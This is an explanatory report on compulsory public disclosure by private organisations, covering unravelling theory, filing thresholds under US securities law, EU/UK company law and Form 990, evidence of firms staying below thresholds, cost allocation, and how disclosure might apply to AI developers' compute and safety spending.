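# Mandatory public disclosure of financial and resource data by private organisations

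## What compulsory public filing is and why governments require it

Compulsory public filing is a form of regulation in which a government requires private organisations to publish specified facts about themselves. Companies that sell shares to the public publish audited accounts. In the United States, most tax-exempt organisations publish an annual return, and many factories publish the weight of toxic chemicals they release. These rules require only disclosure, though other laws may cap emissions or forbid fraud. Investors, donors, neighbours and journalists decide what to do with the figures.

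*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) dates mandatory disclosure in US federal law to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which followed exposés of the meat-packing and patent-medicine trades. Laws on company accounts, loan terms and toxic releases came later. According to a review in The American Prospect, *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) counted 133 broadly similar policies that the federal government adopted between 1996 and 2005. Scandals or disasters have often prompted such laws. They are hard to pass at other times because the costs of filing fall on a few organisations with good reason to lobby, while the benefits are spread thinly over a large public.

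### What counts as a disclosure regime

A disclosure regime is a legal duty to publish specified information, together with the rules on who files, what, when and under what penalty. The document an organisation submits is its filing. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015) uses a wider definition that covers any central authority that writes reporting rules, monitors compliance and punishes breaches, even if the information goes only to a government agency. The narrower definition fits public filing better because most readers of a public filing cannot demand more information from the organisation.

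Fung and colleagues use the term "targeted transparency" for a version of compulsory public filing in which organisations must publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices to further a specific policy aim. Such a law must specify its purpose, which organisations must file, what information they must disclose, the format and place of publication, and how the rules will be enforced. Targeted transparency differs from warning labels, which give an instruction without the underlying facts, and from freedom-of-information laws, which open up government in general without aiming to inform a particular decision.

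Confidential reporting to a regulator can involve the same facts and penalties as public filing, but only the regulator sees the reports. Fung and colleagues wrote in 2007 that in most American communities, restaurant hygiene inspectors' findings stayed in government files, where officials could act on them but diners could not. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post a letter grade from A to C in the window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Confidential reporting lets a regulator collect details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the regulator's diligence.

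Voluntary reports are public, but companies have no duty to publish them. Even if a company reports carefully and pays an outside firm to check its work, it still chooses which figures to include, how to calculate them and whether to publish again next year.

### Three families of filings

Company accounts are the oldest and most developed kind of compulsory filing. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 aimed to reduce hidden risks to investors, and public companies now file unaudited accounts every quarter and audited accounts every year. Before first selling shares to the public, a company must also file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form S-1. Companies already have much of this information because managers need it to run the business. The accounts use money as a common unit, and bookkeeping links the figures, so an auditor can check them against one another.

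Charity returns serve readers who have fewer other ways to judge an organisation. A donor usually does not receive the service that the donation pays for, and a charity has no share price to reflect what better-informed people think of it. In the United States, most tax-exempt organisations file Form 990 with the tax authority each year, and the public may read it. The form covers income, spending and senior staff pay, and many filers must also divide their spending among programmes, administration and fundraising. This requires cost allocation, which means splitting a shared expense, such as the salary of a director who runs programmes and raises money, among the purposes it serves.

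Physical resource data make up the third family. The leading American example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Each covered facility reports every year how many pounds of each listed chemical it released into air, water or ground. Unlike company accounts, these figures often did not exist beforehand, and Fung and colleagues note that many companies had to set up systems to track and add up their releases for the first time. Readers also cannot tell from a weight in pounds how poisonous a chemical is or who breathes it. A duty on AI developers to publish their use of compute, the processing power used to train, study and run AI models, would belong to this family. A duty to publish their spending on safety would be more like a charity return and would raise the same problem of how to allocate costs.

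### Why firms might publish without compulsion

A law may not be necessary. Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that sellers with something to hide will publish anyway. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines what a law compelling disclosure could add to a law against lying. In its example, a seller knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a closed box. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller expects this and reports the true number.

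With several firms, the process happens in steps. For example, five firms might sell products worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to a buyer. Each firm knows the value of its own product, but buyers know only the five values, not which product has which value.

- If all five stay silent, buyers offer the average, 30. The firms worth 40 and 50 do better by publishing.
- The silent group is now 10, 20 and 30, with an average of 20, so the firm worth 30 publishes.
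- The last two average 15, so the firm worth 20 publishes.
- One firm remains silent, and buyers know that it is worth 10.

If buyers offer a price *p* for a silent firm's product, every firm whose product is worth more than *p* publishes. Buyers then lower their offer, and the price keeps falling until it reaches the value of the least valuable product.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has many pieces of data and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant to the purchase. If markets worked this way, compulsory filing would add expense without providing any more information.

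Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several of them often fail. Usually the first to fail is the assumption that disclosure is free. Suppose that publishing costs each of the five firms 12. The firms worth 50 and 40 still publish, and keep 38 and 28. The firm worth 30 would keep only 18, which is less than the 20 that buyers offer for each silent firm, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops.

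The seller must also know its own quality, and buyers must know that it does. If disclosure is free again but the market includes five more firms that look the same from outside, have never measured their quality and are worth 30 on average, the firms worth 10 and 20 can hide among them. Buyers will then offer each silent firm about 26, the group's average. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller in this position, whose tests sometimes give no clear result. The seller announces a high result and says nothing about a low one. Milgrom stated that his own result depends on buyers being able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which few readers of a voluntary corporate report can do.

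Buyers also have to notice when a seller withholds information, and assume the worst. Restaurants did not usually display poor sanitation reports until the law required it, and patients may go on believing that their own hospital is above average. Limited attention causes a different problem. In a second model, Milgrom let the buyer take in only a fixed number of the seller's data points. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, up to that number. A sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but still never sees them.

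Competition does not reliably lead firms to disclose information. Dranove and Jin describe models in which two rivals both withhold information, even when disclosure is free, because clear information would intensify price competition between them. A whole industry may also share an interest in withholding information. No cigarette maker wanted to publish the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all brands.

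### The case for compulsion

Unravelling depends on buyers offering a lower price when a firm stays silent. People who live beside a factory may buy nothing from it, so they can't put this pressure on it to disclose its emissions. The clearest reason for a mandate is that disclosure benefits outsiders whose interests the firm has little reason to consider. Fung and colleagues found that American governments stepped in when missing information raised risks to the public, hid poor services, sustained discrimination or allowed corruption to continue. Outsiders benefit from ordinary accounts too. One company's results help investors to value its competitors, and a single public filing saves many analysts from each having to find the same facts.

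Requiring only some firms to report can also shift harmful activities to firms that are exempt. *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards*, a study of compulsory reporting on corporate social responsibility, warns that these activities may move abroad or to private firms if only public US companies must report.

Another argument for compulsory filing is comparability, which applies even where most firms already publish something. Without a rule, each firm can choose the measure that flatters it, and readers cannot rank ten firms on ten different measures. A disclosure regime can fix the measure, the period and the format. Even figures in the same unit may not be comparable if firms estimate them differently. The toxic-release rules required companies to report in pounds but let them choose among estimating techniques, and Fung and colleagues report that changes of technique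 sometimes produced sudden drops in reported pollution with no matching drop in real releases.

A legal duty to file can also make a company's promise of disclosure believable. A company seeking money would like to assure investors that it will publish bad results as readily as good ones, but investors know it will have good reason to stay quiet in a bad year. A duty backed by penalties removes that choice, which may help the company raise money on better terms. The prospect of bad results can also discourage voluntary publication in good years. Dranove and Jin cite work suggesting that a seller with a high score may withhold it for fear of having to reveal a lower one later.

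Dranove and Jin report that, in theory, a mandate is wasteful when firms stay silent only because publishing is expensive. In the example with a publishing cost of 12, a mandate would make the three silent firms spend 36 in total. Buyers already pay the right price for that group on average, so the main effect would be to raise the price of the group's best product by 10 and lower the price of its worst by 10. The calculation changes if better information also alters what people buy or what firms produce, which is usually what legislators hope for.

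Compulsory disclosure can reduce how much anyone knows. A drug company that must publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies. A law can prevent this by requiring organisations to produce a figure as well as publish it, as the toxic-release law did. Firms may also improve whatever the filing measures and neglect the rest. Hospital report cards, for instance, can encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Another drawback for firms is that competitors read their filings.

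### From filing to response

A filing changes nothing by its own existence. Fung and colleagues describe a cycle that runs from the organisation to the reader and back:

1. The organisation publishes the required information.
2. Users find it, understand it and see its bearing on a decision they face.
3. Users act differently: they buy, invest, give, complain or campaign.
4. The organisation notices the change and understands the reason for it.
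5. The organisation alters its practices in the direction that the law intended.

The last few words of the fifth step matter because disclosure can change behaviour without advancing its aim. For example, a nutrition label meant to reduce heart disease might lead shoppers to choose biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat.

The cycle can fail at any step. American employers must provide data sheets on hazardous chemicals at work, but one study found that workers could understand only about 60 per cent of the content. Even a worker who understands the sheet may be unable to change jobs or to persuade a manager to use another chemical. Notices of plant closures are easy to read, but they arrive 60 days before the closure, long after the company has made its decision. Even when people act on the information, companies can be slow to respond. A carmaker that loses sales over a poor rollover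 rating may need three or four years to redesign the car.

The users of published data can be organisations or professionals rather than individual members of the public. US banks publish figures on whom they lend to, which few mortgage applicants consult but community groups and bank regulators do. Banks take notice when they want approval for a merger, because regulators then review their lending. Similarly, analysts, brokers and fund managers read company accounts that most investors would not. Fung and colleagues compared eight American disclosure regimes and judged that only company accounts and restaurant grades had become firmly part of how both users and filers make decisions. These ratings are their own interpretation of the studies available in 2007, so they are more useful for identifying where a regime may fail than for measuring success.

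Compulsory filing can also change a company's behaviour even if no one outside the company reads the report. Some chief executives reported that they first paid attention to their company's total toxic releases when the law made them sign the report. Others may act early because they expect bad publicity. A disclosure law can therefore do some good with few readers, but this depends on managers disliking what they find.

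### How much evidence there was

Whether the benefits of compulsory filing exceed its costs is an empirical question, and Leuz and Wysocki concluded in their survey that researchers were far from answering it. They found little evidence that disclosure rules caused particular outcomes, and even less on market-wide effects, including the benefits to outsiders that are central to the economic case for regulation. They also found too little evidence on real effects, meaning changes in what organisations do rather than what they report.

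The effects of disclosure laws are hard to measure, largely because of how governments introduce them. Legislators often act after a scandal, when investors and companies are already changing their behaviour. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, for example, a researcher could not easily separate the effect of new reporting rules from the effect of lost trust. The rules also tend to bind a large group of firms on the same date, which leaves few comparable firms outside them.

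Later studies have added to the evidence, particularly on real effects. Leuz and Wysocki also proposed that legislators introduce a rule for different groups of firms at different times, or set a clear threshold above which it applies, and require firms to keep the data that a later evaluation would need. They accept that staggered dates raise a question of fairness, because similar firms are treated differently for a while, to be weighed against the value of finding out whether the rule works.

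## Deciding who files, what is made public and when

Before defining any figures, the designers of a disclosure regime must decide which organisations file, how large they must be, where each organisation's boundary lies, which parts of the filing the public can read, and how soon and in what format those parts appear. These choices differ greatly between US securities law, European and British company law, and the Form 990 system for American tax-exempt organisations.

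### Which organisations must file

In US securities law, the duty to publish accounts depends more on who owns a company than on how big it is. According to *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company must file if it lists its shares on a US exchange. It must also file if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 registered holders, or at least 500 who are not "accredited investors", a category that consists mainly of wealthy people and institutions. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count. The SEC notes that 500 holders of any kind were enough before Congress changed the law in 2012. A private company can therefore grow very large without publishing accounts, as long as it raises money from relatively few investors.

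Under European law, whether a company must file depends first on its legal form. Breuer explains in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?* that limited-liability companies in the European Union must publish audited accounts whether or not their shares trade publicly, but that private companies below certain sizes get exemptions. The UK kept a similar system after leaving the EU.

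Form 990 follows tax status, though churches are exempt and the smallest organisations send only a brief electronic notice.

| | US securities law | EU and UK company law | Form 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Companies with listed shares, a registered public offering, or enough assets and shareholders | Limited-liability companies, public and private | Most tax-exempt organisations |
| Size tiers | By public float, the market value of shares that insiders do not own: $700 million or more; $75 million to $700 million, with an exception for low revenue; below $75 million | A company is small if it stays within two of three limits. EU: assets of €5 million, sales of €10 million, 50 employees; member states may raise the money limits by half. UK: £7.5 million, £15 million, 50 employees | Receipts normally up to $50,000: electronic notice. Receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000: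 short form. Larger: full form. Private foundations file their own form at any size |
| What is public | Nearly the whole filing | Small companies: in many countries, a shortened balance sheet only. Larger companies: an income statement too | Nearly the whole return, without the names of most charities' donors |
| Deadline after year-end | Annual report: 60, 75 or 90 days by tier. Quarterly report: 40 or 45 days | EU: up to 12 months. UK: nine months for private companies, six for public ones | Four and a half months, plus a six-month extension on request |
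| Where it appears | The SEC's online database, at once | National company registers | The tax authority's website, in batches; the organisation must also supply copies on request |

The American corporate deadlines in the table come from *Evaluating Your Large Accelerated Filer Status This Year* (2024), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. The UK size limits apply to financial years that began on or after 6 April 2025.

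Disclosure rules differ greatly by country and type of organisation. Suppose a company has three owners, 200 employees and annual sales of €40 million. In the United States it publishes no accounts, although a charity of the same size must file a full Form 990. In Germany the company must publish an income statement because it exceeds the limits for both sales and staff.

### Setting the size threshold

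A size threshold spares small organisations the cost of disclosure, which is a heavier burden for them than for large ones. Which organisations are exempt depends on how size is measured. Breuer points out that a limit of 50 employees covers more firms in industries that rely on labour than in those that rely on machinery. A company that spends most of its money on equipment could have very high costs and still fall below an employee limit. The European rules reduce this problem by using three measures of size, and a company normally changes category only after crossing two of the limits for two years in a row.

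The share of companies above a monetary threshold also changes over time if nobody updates the figure. The SEC's 2005 rule, *Revisions to Accelerated Filer Definition and Accelerated Deadlines for Filing Periodic Reports*, gave the shortest deadline to companies with a public float of at least $700 million, which were then 18 per cent of public companies. The SEC never adjusted the figure, and the group has grown to 35.4 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories and Increased Access to Scaled Disclosure*. European governments have tended to do the opposite. They raised their limits for assets and sales faster than inflation, so the share of exempt firms grew.

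In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the $700 million threshold to $2 billion. *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, 2026) reports that about 19 per cent of public companies would then face the fullest requirements. These companies hold 93.5 per cent of total public float, compared with 98.8 per cent for the companies that face those requirements now. A high threshold can therefore release many filers with little loss of coverage where a few organisations account for most of an activity. The other 81 per cent of companies could leave out items such as risk factors and the ratio of the chief executive's pay to that of the typical employee. Newly public companies would have the lighter duties for at least five years, even if they were worth far more than $2 billion. The changes were still proposals in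 late November 2026, when A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date for the final rules.

Companies near a threshold may cross it repeatedly as their size fluctuates. The SEC proposal would average the share price over ten trading days and require two consecutive years above or below $2 billion before a company changes tier. Perry and colleagues note that two companies of the same size may then have different duties because of their histories. Another solution is to set the threshold for leaving lower than the one for entering. A company that began filing because it had 2,000 shareholders may stop only when it has fewer than 300, or fewer than 500 if its assets have stayed below $10 million for three years, according to the SEC's *Suspending Reporting Obligations* (2024).

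### How firms stay below a threshold

Companies can also stay small to avoid disclosure. Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, measured how often this happens, using the accounts of private firms in 12 countries from 2003 to 2011. If firms ignored the size thresholds, the number of firms would decline smoothly as size increased. A surplus of firms just below a threshold and a shortage just above it suggest avoidance. The researchers compared firms within 2 per cent of a threshold on either side, which gave about 504,000 observations of assets, sales or staff numbers. Some countries set different thresholds for publication and for compulsory audits, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each requirement separately.

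The researchers estimated that at least 8 per cent of firms that would otherwise have been just above a threshold reduced their size to avoid publishing an income statement, which shows a firm's profit. About 4 per cent did so to avoid an audit. Thresholds that added only a cash-flow statement or other details had little effect. The 8 per cent is probably an underestimate, because a firm can exceed the assets limit and still count as small on sales and staff. The researchers calculated that the assets limit made a difference to only about a third of the firms just above it, and that at least 24 per cent of that third reduced their size to avoid it.

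Two further results make coincidence unlikely. When the UK raised its assets limit from £2.8 million to £3.26 million in 2009, the cluster of firms moved from the old limit to the new one. Signs that firms were avoiding publication became clearly visible only from 2007, when an EU directive required company registers to make accounts available electronically. Before then, competitors in many countries had to visit a local registry for a paper copy. Signs that firms were avoiding audits showed no such change. Since these firms had to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities anyway, Bernard and colleagues conclude that they mainly feared what competitors would learn.

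Firms that reduced their assets to avoid publication cut them by about 6.5 per cent on average. Bernard and colleagues illustrate the cost with a British firm that has assets of £2,982,000 when the limit is £2.8 million. It can sell £182,000 of unpaid customer invoices to a finance company and use the proceeds to repay debt. At a typical charge of 3 to 4 per cent, this costs between £5,460 and £7,280, or 7 to 9 per cent of the median income of British firms near the threshold. The firm can go on making and selling the same goods. Some firms use more damaging methods, such as paying overtime or hiring agency workers to avoid taking on staff, or delaying sales.

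These estimates describe small firms close to a limit, so they cannot predict how a multinational would behave. But they show that firms will make sacrifices to keep even basic figures private. Increasing disclosure duties gradually, instead of making the income statement public at a single limit, would weaken the incentive to stay below it.

### Where the organisation ends

Splitting a firm in two lowers its assets, sales and staff numbers at once. Bernard and colleagues found this tactic uncommon because it is expensive for a small business. In Germany, fees alone typically exceed €20,000, and each new firm then needs its own accounts, invoicing and payroll. These costs would be trivial for an organisation that spends hundreds of millions.

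A disclosure regime can apply its threshold to the combined total for all organisations under common control, so that a group does not escape disclosure because its spending is divided among them. If three sister companies each spend $400 million on research, none of them reaches a threshold of $500 million, although the group spends $1.2 billion. Consolidated accounts already present a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as one organisation, and cancel out sales between them. US-listed companies publish consolidated accounts, and European law requires them from larger groups in addition to the accounts of individual companies. Form 990 generally covers one legal entity. A charity that controls a company or another charity must list it on a separate schedule, together with certain transactions between them, but does not add that organisation's finances to the main return.

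Consolidation can also hide what readers want to know. When a large technology company reports only group totals, readers may be unable to pick out the figures for its research laboratory. A laboratory that files alone, however, may report payments to its parent with little indication of what they were for. The group is therefore the better unit for deciding who must file, but the filing may also need separate figures for the part of the group that the law is about.

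### Which parts to publish

A regime can require an organisation to prepare more than it publishes. In the years that Bernard and colleagues studied, small British and German firms had full accounts, but the law required them to publish only a shortened balance sheet. The researchers checked 2,000 original filings from such firms and found that only about 9 per cent voluntarily included an income statement, whereas slightly more than 20 per cent had chosen to have an audit. Many firms evidently found reliable accounts useful but did not want to make them public.

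Form 990 returns are public except for items the law protects, such as donors' names. Adding questions to the form therefore makes more information public, unless the law protects the answers. In April 2026 the Treasury announced that the form would ask for more about government grants and contracts, and about fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives money on behalf of a project that has no tax exemption of its own. The announcement did not specify the new questions, according to EY's *Treasury announces pending Form 990 revisions amid push for greater transparency* (2026).

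### Deadlines, delays and formats

Short deadlines give readers fresher figures but leave filers less time to prepare them. The SEC allows smaller companies more time because they have fewer accounting staff. In May 2026, it also proposed letting companies replace their quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. Academic critics consider the plan's benefits overstated, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Long deadlines also let reluctant firms delay disclosure. Private Dutch firms had 13 months to file in the period covered by *Can Firms Foresee the Proprietary Cost of Mandatory Public Disclosure?* (2020), which measures a firm's unwillingness to disclose by how long it delayed filing.

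A deadline for filers achieves little if the government then delays releasing the filings. Reports to the SEC become public as soon as a company submits them, but Form 990 returns go to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, which releases them later. In 2015, after losing a lawsuit, the IRS began publishing returns as machine-readable files, which software can search and compare without anyone retyping the figures. It posted new files every month until staff shortages during the pandemic slowed the work.

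By the end of 2022 the IRS was behind on publishing nearly half a million nonprofit tax returns, according to ProPublica's *IRS Hasn't Released Nearly Half Million Nonprofit Tax Records*. The agency had started to publish returns on its own website, and twice uploaded several hundred thousand confidential forms by mistake. After the first error it took down nearly two years' worth of documents. It cleared the backlog in 2023 by releasing more than 900,000 filings, according to ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer Adds a Million New Form 990s*.

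Most of the charities had filed on time, but the delay still hurt them. Charity Navigator, a rating organisation, was showing donors two-year-old information, and its chief executive said that charities whose finances had improved were unhappy about it. Some charities were suspected of not filing at all. State regulators lost evidence they use in fraud investigations, and Open990, a company with a search tool for the returns, closed. Charity Navigator invited charities to upload their returns directly, but only hundreds had by the end of 2022, which suggests that a voluntary channel cannot quickly replace an official one.

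The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 requires tax-exempt organisations to file electronically and the IRS to publish the returns in machine-readable form "as soon as practicable". It sets no deadline for publication. The IRS now posts files in monthly batches, but the Aspen Institute's *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2025), written with charities and researchers who use the data, describe a further outage of about a month in 2025.

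They also report more than 2,000 cases in which the machine-readable returns of large grant-makers omitted some or all of their grants. In some, the recipient was listed as "See attachment". Software checks at filing could reject such an entry. The group also asked for a dated index of each release, because users were downloading more than a terabyte of data to find out which returns were new.

### A threshold on the organisation or on its products

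The thresholds described so far are based on the organisation, but a law can instead attach the duty to a product or an activity. The Toxics Release Inventory combines the two approaches. A factory reports a chemical only if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a set weight of that chemical in a year. Some AI laws and bills apply to developers that use more than a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing, to train a model.

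Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI rules should apply to large developers, regardless of which models they make. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. Training computation, by contrast, has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a Californian bill of that year.

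Computation is also hard to define. A drafter must decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and each answer gives developers a way to stay just under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would discourage developers from looking for those abilities.

Spending is also hard to define. A company could classify research staff as product staff, and a regulator cannot easily check the spending of a private company that publishes no accounts. Revenue is easier to verify, but a developer may spend billions before it earns much, while a supermarket chain with large sales may do no AI research. An organisational threshold can also miss a small developer with an unusually capable model.

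The organisation is still the more natural unit for an annual report on compute or safety spending, because both figures are totals across many models and projects. A law could cover the exceptional small developer by adding a second trigger, based on a single model, that brings the whole organisation into the regime. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such mixed designs possible.

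## Defining the figures to be filed

Once legislators have decided who files, they must define each figure closely enough that two organisations with the same facts would report the same number. Suppose a law requires hospitals to publish what they spend on training staff. One hospital might count only course fees, while another adds the wages of the nurses who attend. To make their figures comparable, the law needs:

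- a definition, which settles whether those wages count
- a unit, such as dollars or hours of training
- a period, with a rule for a course that a hospital pays for in December and holds in January
- a rule for shared costs, such as a room that the hospital uses for both training and treatment
- a note on method, in which the hospital states whether it used records or an estimate, and what it has changed since the previous year.

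Changing a definition can substantially change the figure reported. The chipmaker Nvidia used to divide its revenue among countries by where it billed each customer, but switched to where the customer has its headquarters. According to the National Law Review's *How Companies Change Segment Disclosure* (2026), this raised China's share of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2025 from 13.1 to 19.2 per cent, an increase of $7.9 billion, although the sales themselves were unchanged. Singapore, which had accounted for 18 per cent, was no longer listed separately. Readers could measure the effect because Nvidia recalculated the earlier year by the new method, but they still could not easily compare it with other companies, since only 12 of the 665 annual reports in the same review used customers' headquarters.

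### The functional expense table

Part IX of Form 990 is a table of a charity's spending. Each row is a kind of expense, such as salaries or travel, with up to 26 rows by Nonprofit Quarterly's count. The columns divide each row's total among programmes, administration (which the form calls "management and general") and fundraising. A charity that spends $100,000 on travel might enter $70,000 for visits to its projects, $10,000 for board meetings and $20,000 for meetings with donors. The programme expense ratio is the total of the programme column divided by total spending. Ling and Roberts (2024) describe it in *Identical ratios* as the most common financial measure for evaluating nonprofits.

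Charities and social welfare groups that file the full form must complete all three columns, but this is optional for other tax-exempt filers, according to Wegner CPAs' *Cost Allocation on the IRS Form 900*. US accounting rules have also required nonprofits to include a similar table in their financial statements for years that began after 15 December 2017.

A charity has little choice about which column to use for some costs. The IRS's *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VIII through XI) Instructions* (2008), a draft, put all the expenses of raising contributions under fundraising, with professional fundraisers' fees on a separate line. Most accounting and legal costs must go under administration. Charities have to use more judgement in classifying salaries, office costs and travel. A charity can generally use the cost allocation system from its own accounts, and Thomson Reuters describes a tax program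 that lets the person preparing the return enter a percentage for each function.

A single activity can also serve two purposes, as when a charity sends out a leaflet that explains the signs of a stroke and asks for a donation. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (1992) told charities to disclose the joint cost of such a campaign if they counted any part of it as programme spending. This lets readers see how much of the programme total may come from appeals for money.

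### How shared costs change the ratio

Suppose a charity spends $10 million. It can trace $6.5 million directly to programmes, $1 million to fundraising and $0.5 million to administration. The other $2 million pays for a head office that all its staff use. The programme expense ratio depends on how much of that $2 million the charity assigns to programmes.

| $ million | Before dividing shared costs | 40% of shared costs to programmes | 80% of shared costs to programmes |
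|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 6.5 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Fundraising and administration | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Shared | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Programme expense ratio | | 73% | 81% |

The charity could defend either figure. Programme staff might occupy 40 per cent of the building's floor space but make up 80 per cent of the staff based there, because they share desks and often work elsewhere. If the charity switches from floor space to staff numbers, its ratio rises by eight points although its programmes, staff and money stay the same.

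If *a* is the share of the head office cost that is assigned to programmes, the ratio is (6.5 + 2*a*) ÷ 10, so it can be anything from 65 to 85 per cent. Charity Navigator used to set its passing threshold at 85 per cent, which this charity could have reached only by assigning the whole head office cost to programmes. The threshold is now 70 per cent.

A disclosure regime can narrow the range by prescribing a basis for dividing each kind of cost. Floor space is a sensible basis for rent, but dividing a director's salary would require a record of how the director spends the working day. Small charities may lack the staff to keep such records. A less demanding rule would require charities to publish their total shared costs and the percentages they used to divide them. A reader who knew that $2 million was shared could calculate the range and apply the same percentage to every charity's shared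 costs.

Ling and Roberts found signs that these choices affect real returns. They examined 17,451 annual returns from 4,063 mostly large nonprofits, using only years in which total spending had changed by at least 5 per cent. The programme expense ratio would normally change too, since some costs are fixed and others rise with activity, but in 23 per cent of the returns it was almost the same as the year before. These nonprofits appeared to have adjusted mainly the lines over which managers have the most discretion, such as employee benefits, office expenses, travel and the catch-all "other expenses". Some of this may be deliberate misreporting, but a charity that applies fixed percentages every year may also report a steady ratio.

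### Research and development as one figure

Research and development is similarly difficult to define in company accounts. US accounting rules define research as a planned search for new knowledge that a company hopes to use in a new or significantly improved product or process. Development turns that knowledge into a plan or design and includes building prototypes and testing alternatives.

NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reproduces the accounting rules' lists of what usually counts as research and development. Designing and testing a prototype counts, but troubleshooting, routine product testing during commercial production and routine improvements to an existing product do not. A carmaker would therefore include spending on the design of a new brake in its research figure, but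 exclude spending on testing finished brakes on the production line, which is quality control, even though both make the car safer.

Other official definitions cover different costs and activities. The tax rules that NCSES reproduces include lawyers' fees for obtaining a patent, which the accounting rules leave out, so a company can truthfully give investors and the tax authority different totals. The extra software guidance in a government survey of businesses counts work on new algorithms, but not adding a function to an existing program if that needs no scientific or technological advance.

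Companies usually report research and development spending as one figure because accounting rules require only the total. Those rules define research and development by the type of work, not its aim. If a carmaker spends $90 million on developing engines and $10 million on developing brakes, it reports $100 million. If it moves $40 million from engines to brakes the next year, it still reports $100 million. A law that requires companies to disclose spending on safety research therefore needs its own definition of that research.

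Some companies publish their research and development spending by programme as well as in total. Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group, reproduces a table in which the drug company Anacor divides its 2015 research and development expense of $73.9 million among named programmes. Crisaborole, a skin treatment, accounts for $45.0 million. Anacor did not record every cost by programme, so it divided the remaining costs according to the staff assigned to each. This method is simple, but it allocates too little to a programme with few staff and expensive equipment.

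### The new rule on breaking down expenses

Public companies in the United States will soon have to give more detail. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, issued a standard known as ASU 2024-03 after investors asked for a clearer view of companies' costs. FASB's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024) requires a table in the notes to the accounts that breaks down each main expense line, such as cost of sales or research and development. The table must show how much of each line consists of:

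- purchases of inventory
- employee compensation
- depreciation, which is the cost of buildings and equipment spread over the years of their use
- amortisation, the equivalent for intangible assets such as patents
- depletion and similar costs of extracting oil, gas and other natural resources.

The company must describe any remaining amounts in words. It must also report its total selling expenses and, once a year, how it defines them.

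The table resembles the one on Form 990, but its headings are the company's own expense lines instead of three fixed functions. The carmaker might report that its $100 million of research and development included $60 million for pay and $25 million for depreciation. Readers would learn whether this work relied more on people or on equipment, but not how much of the $100 million went to developing brakes.

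Companies may use estimates that are reasonable approximations, and they have some choice over categories. Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* discusses a company that pays a contractor to manufacture its goods. Suppose it pays $50 million, of which $30 million is for materials and $20 million for assembly. It may report all $50 million as purchases of inventory, or $30 million as purchases of inventory and $20 million as "other". Two companies with identical contracts could therefore publish different figures. Each company must apply its approach consistently. If it changes a definition, it must explain why and, unless impracticable, recalculate the figures for the earlier periods it presents.

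The rule covers all public companies. FASB refused a request from smaller public companies for an exemption, according to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2024). Private companies and nonprofits are exempt, but Deloitte notes that a private company must comply when it prepares to sell shares to the public.

The annual requirement applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and the quarterly requirement to quarters in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027. A company that uses the calendar year will first publish the table in early 2028, in its annual report for 2027.

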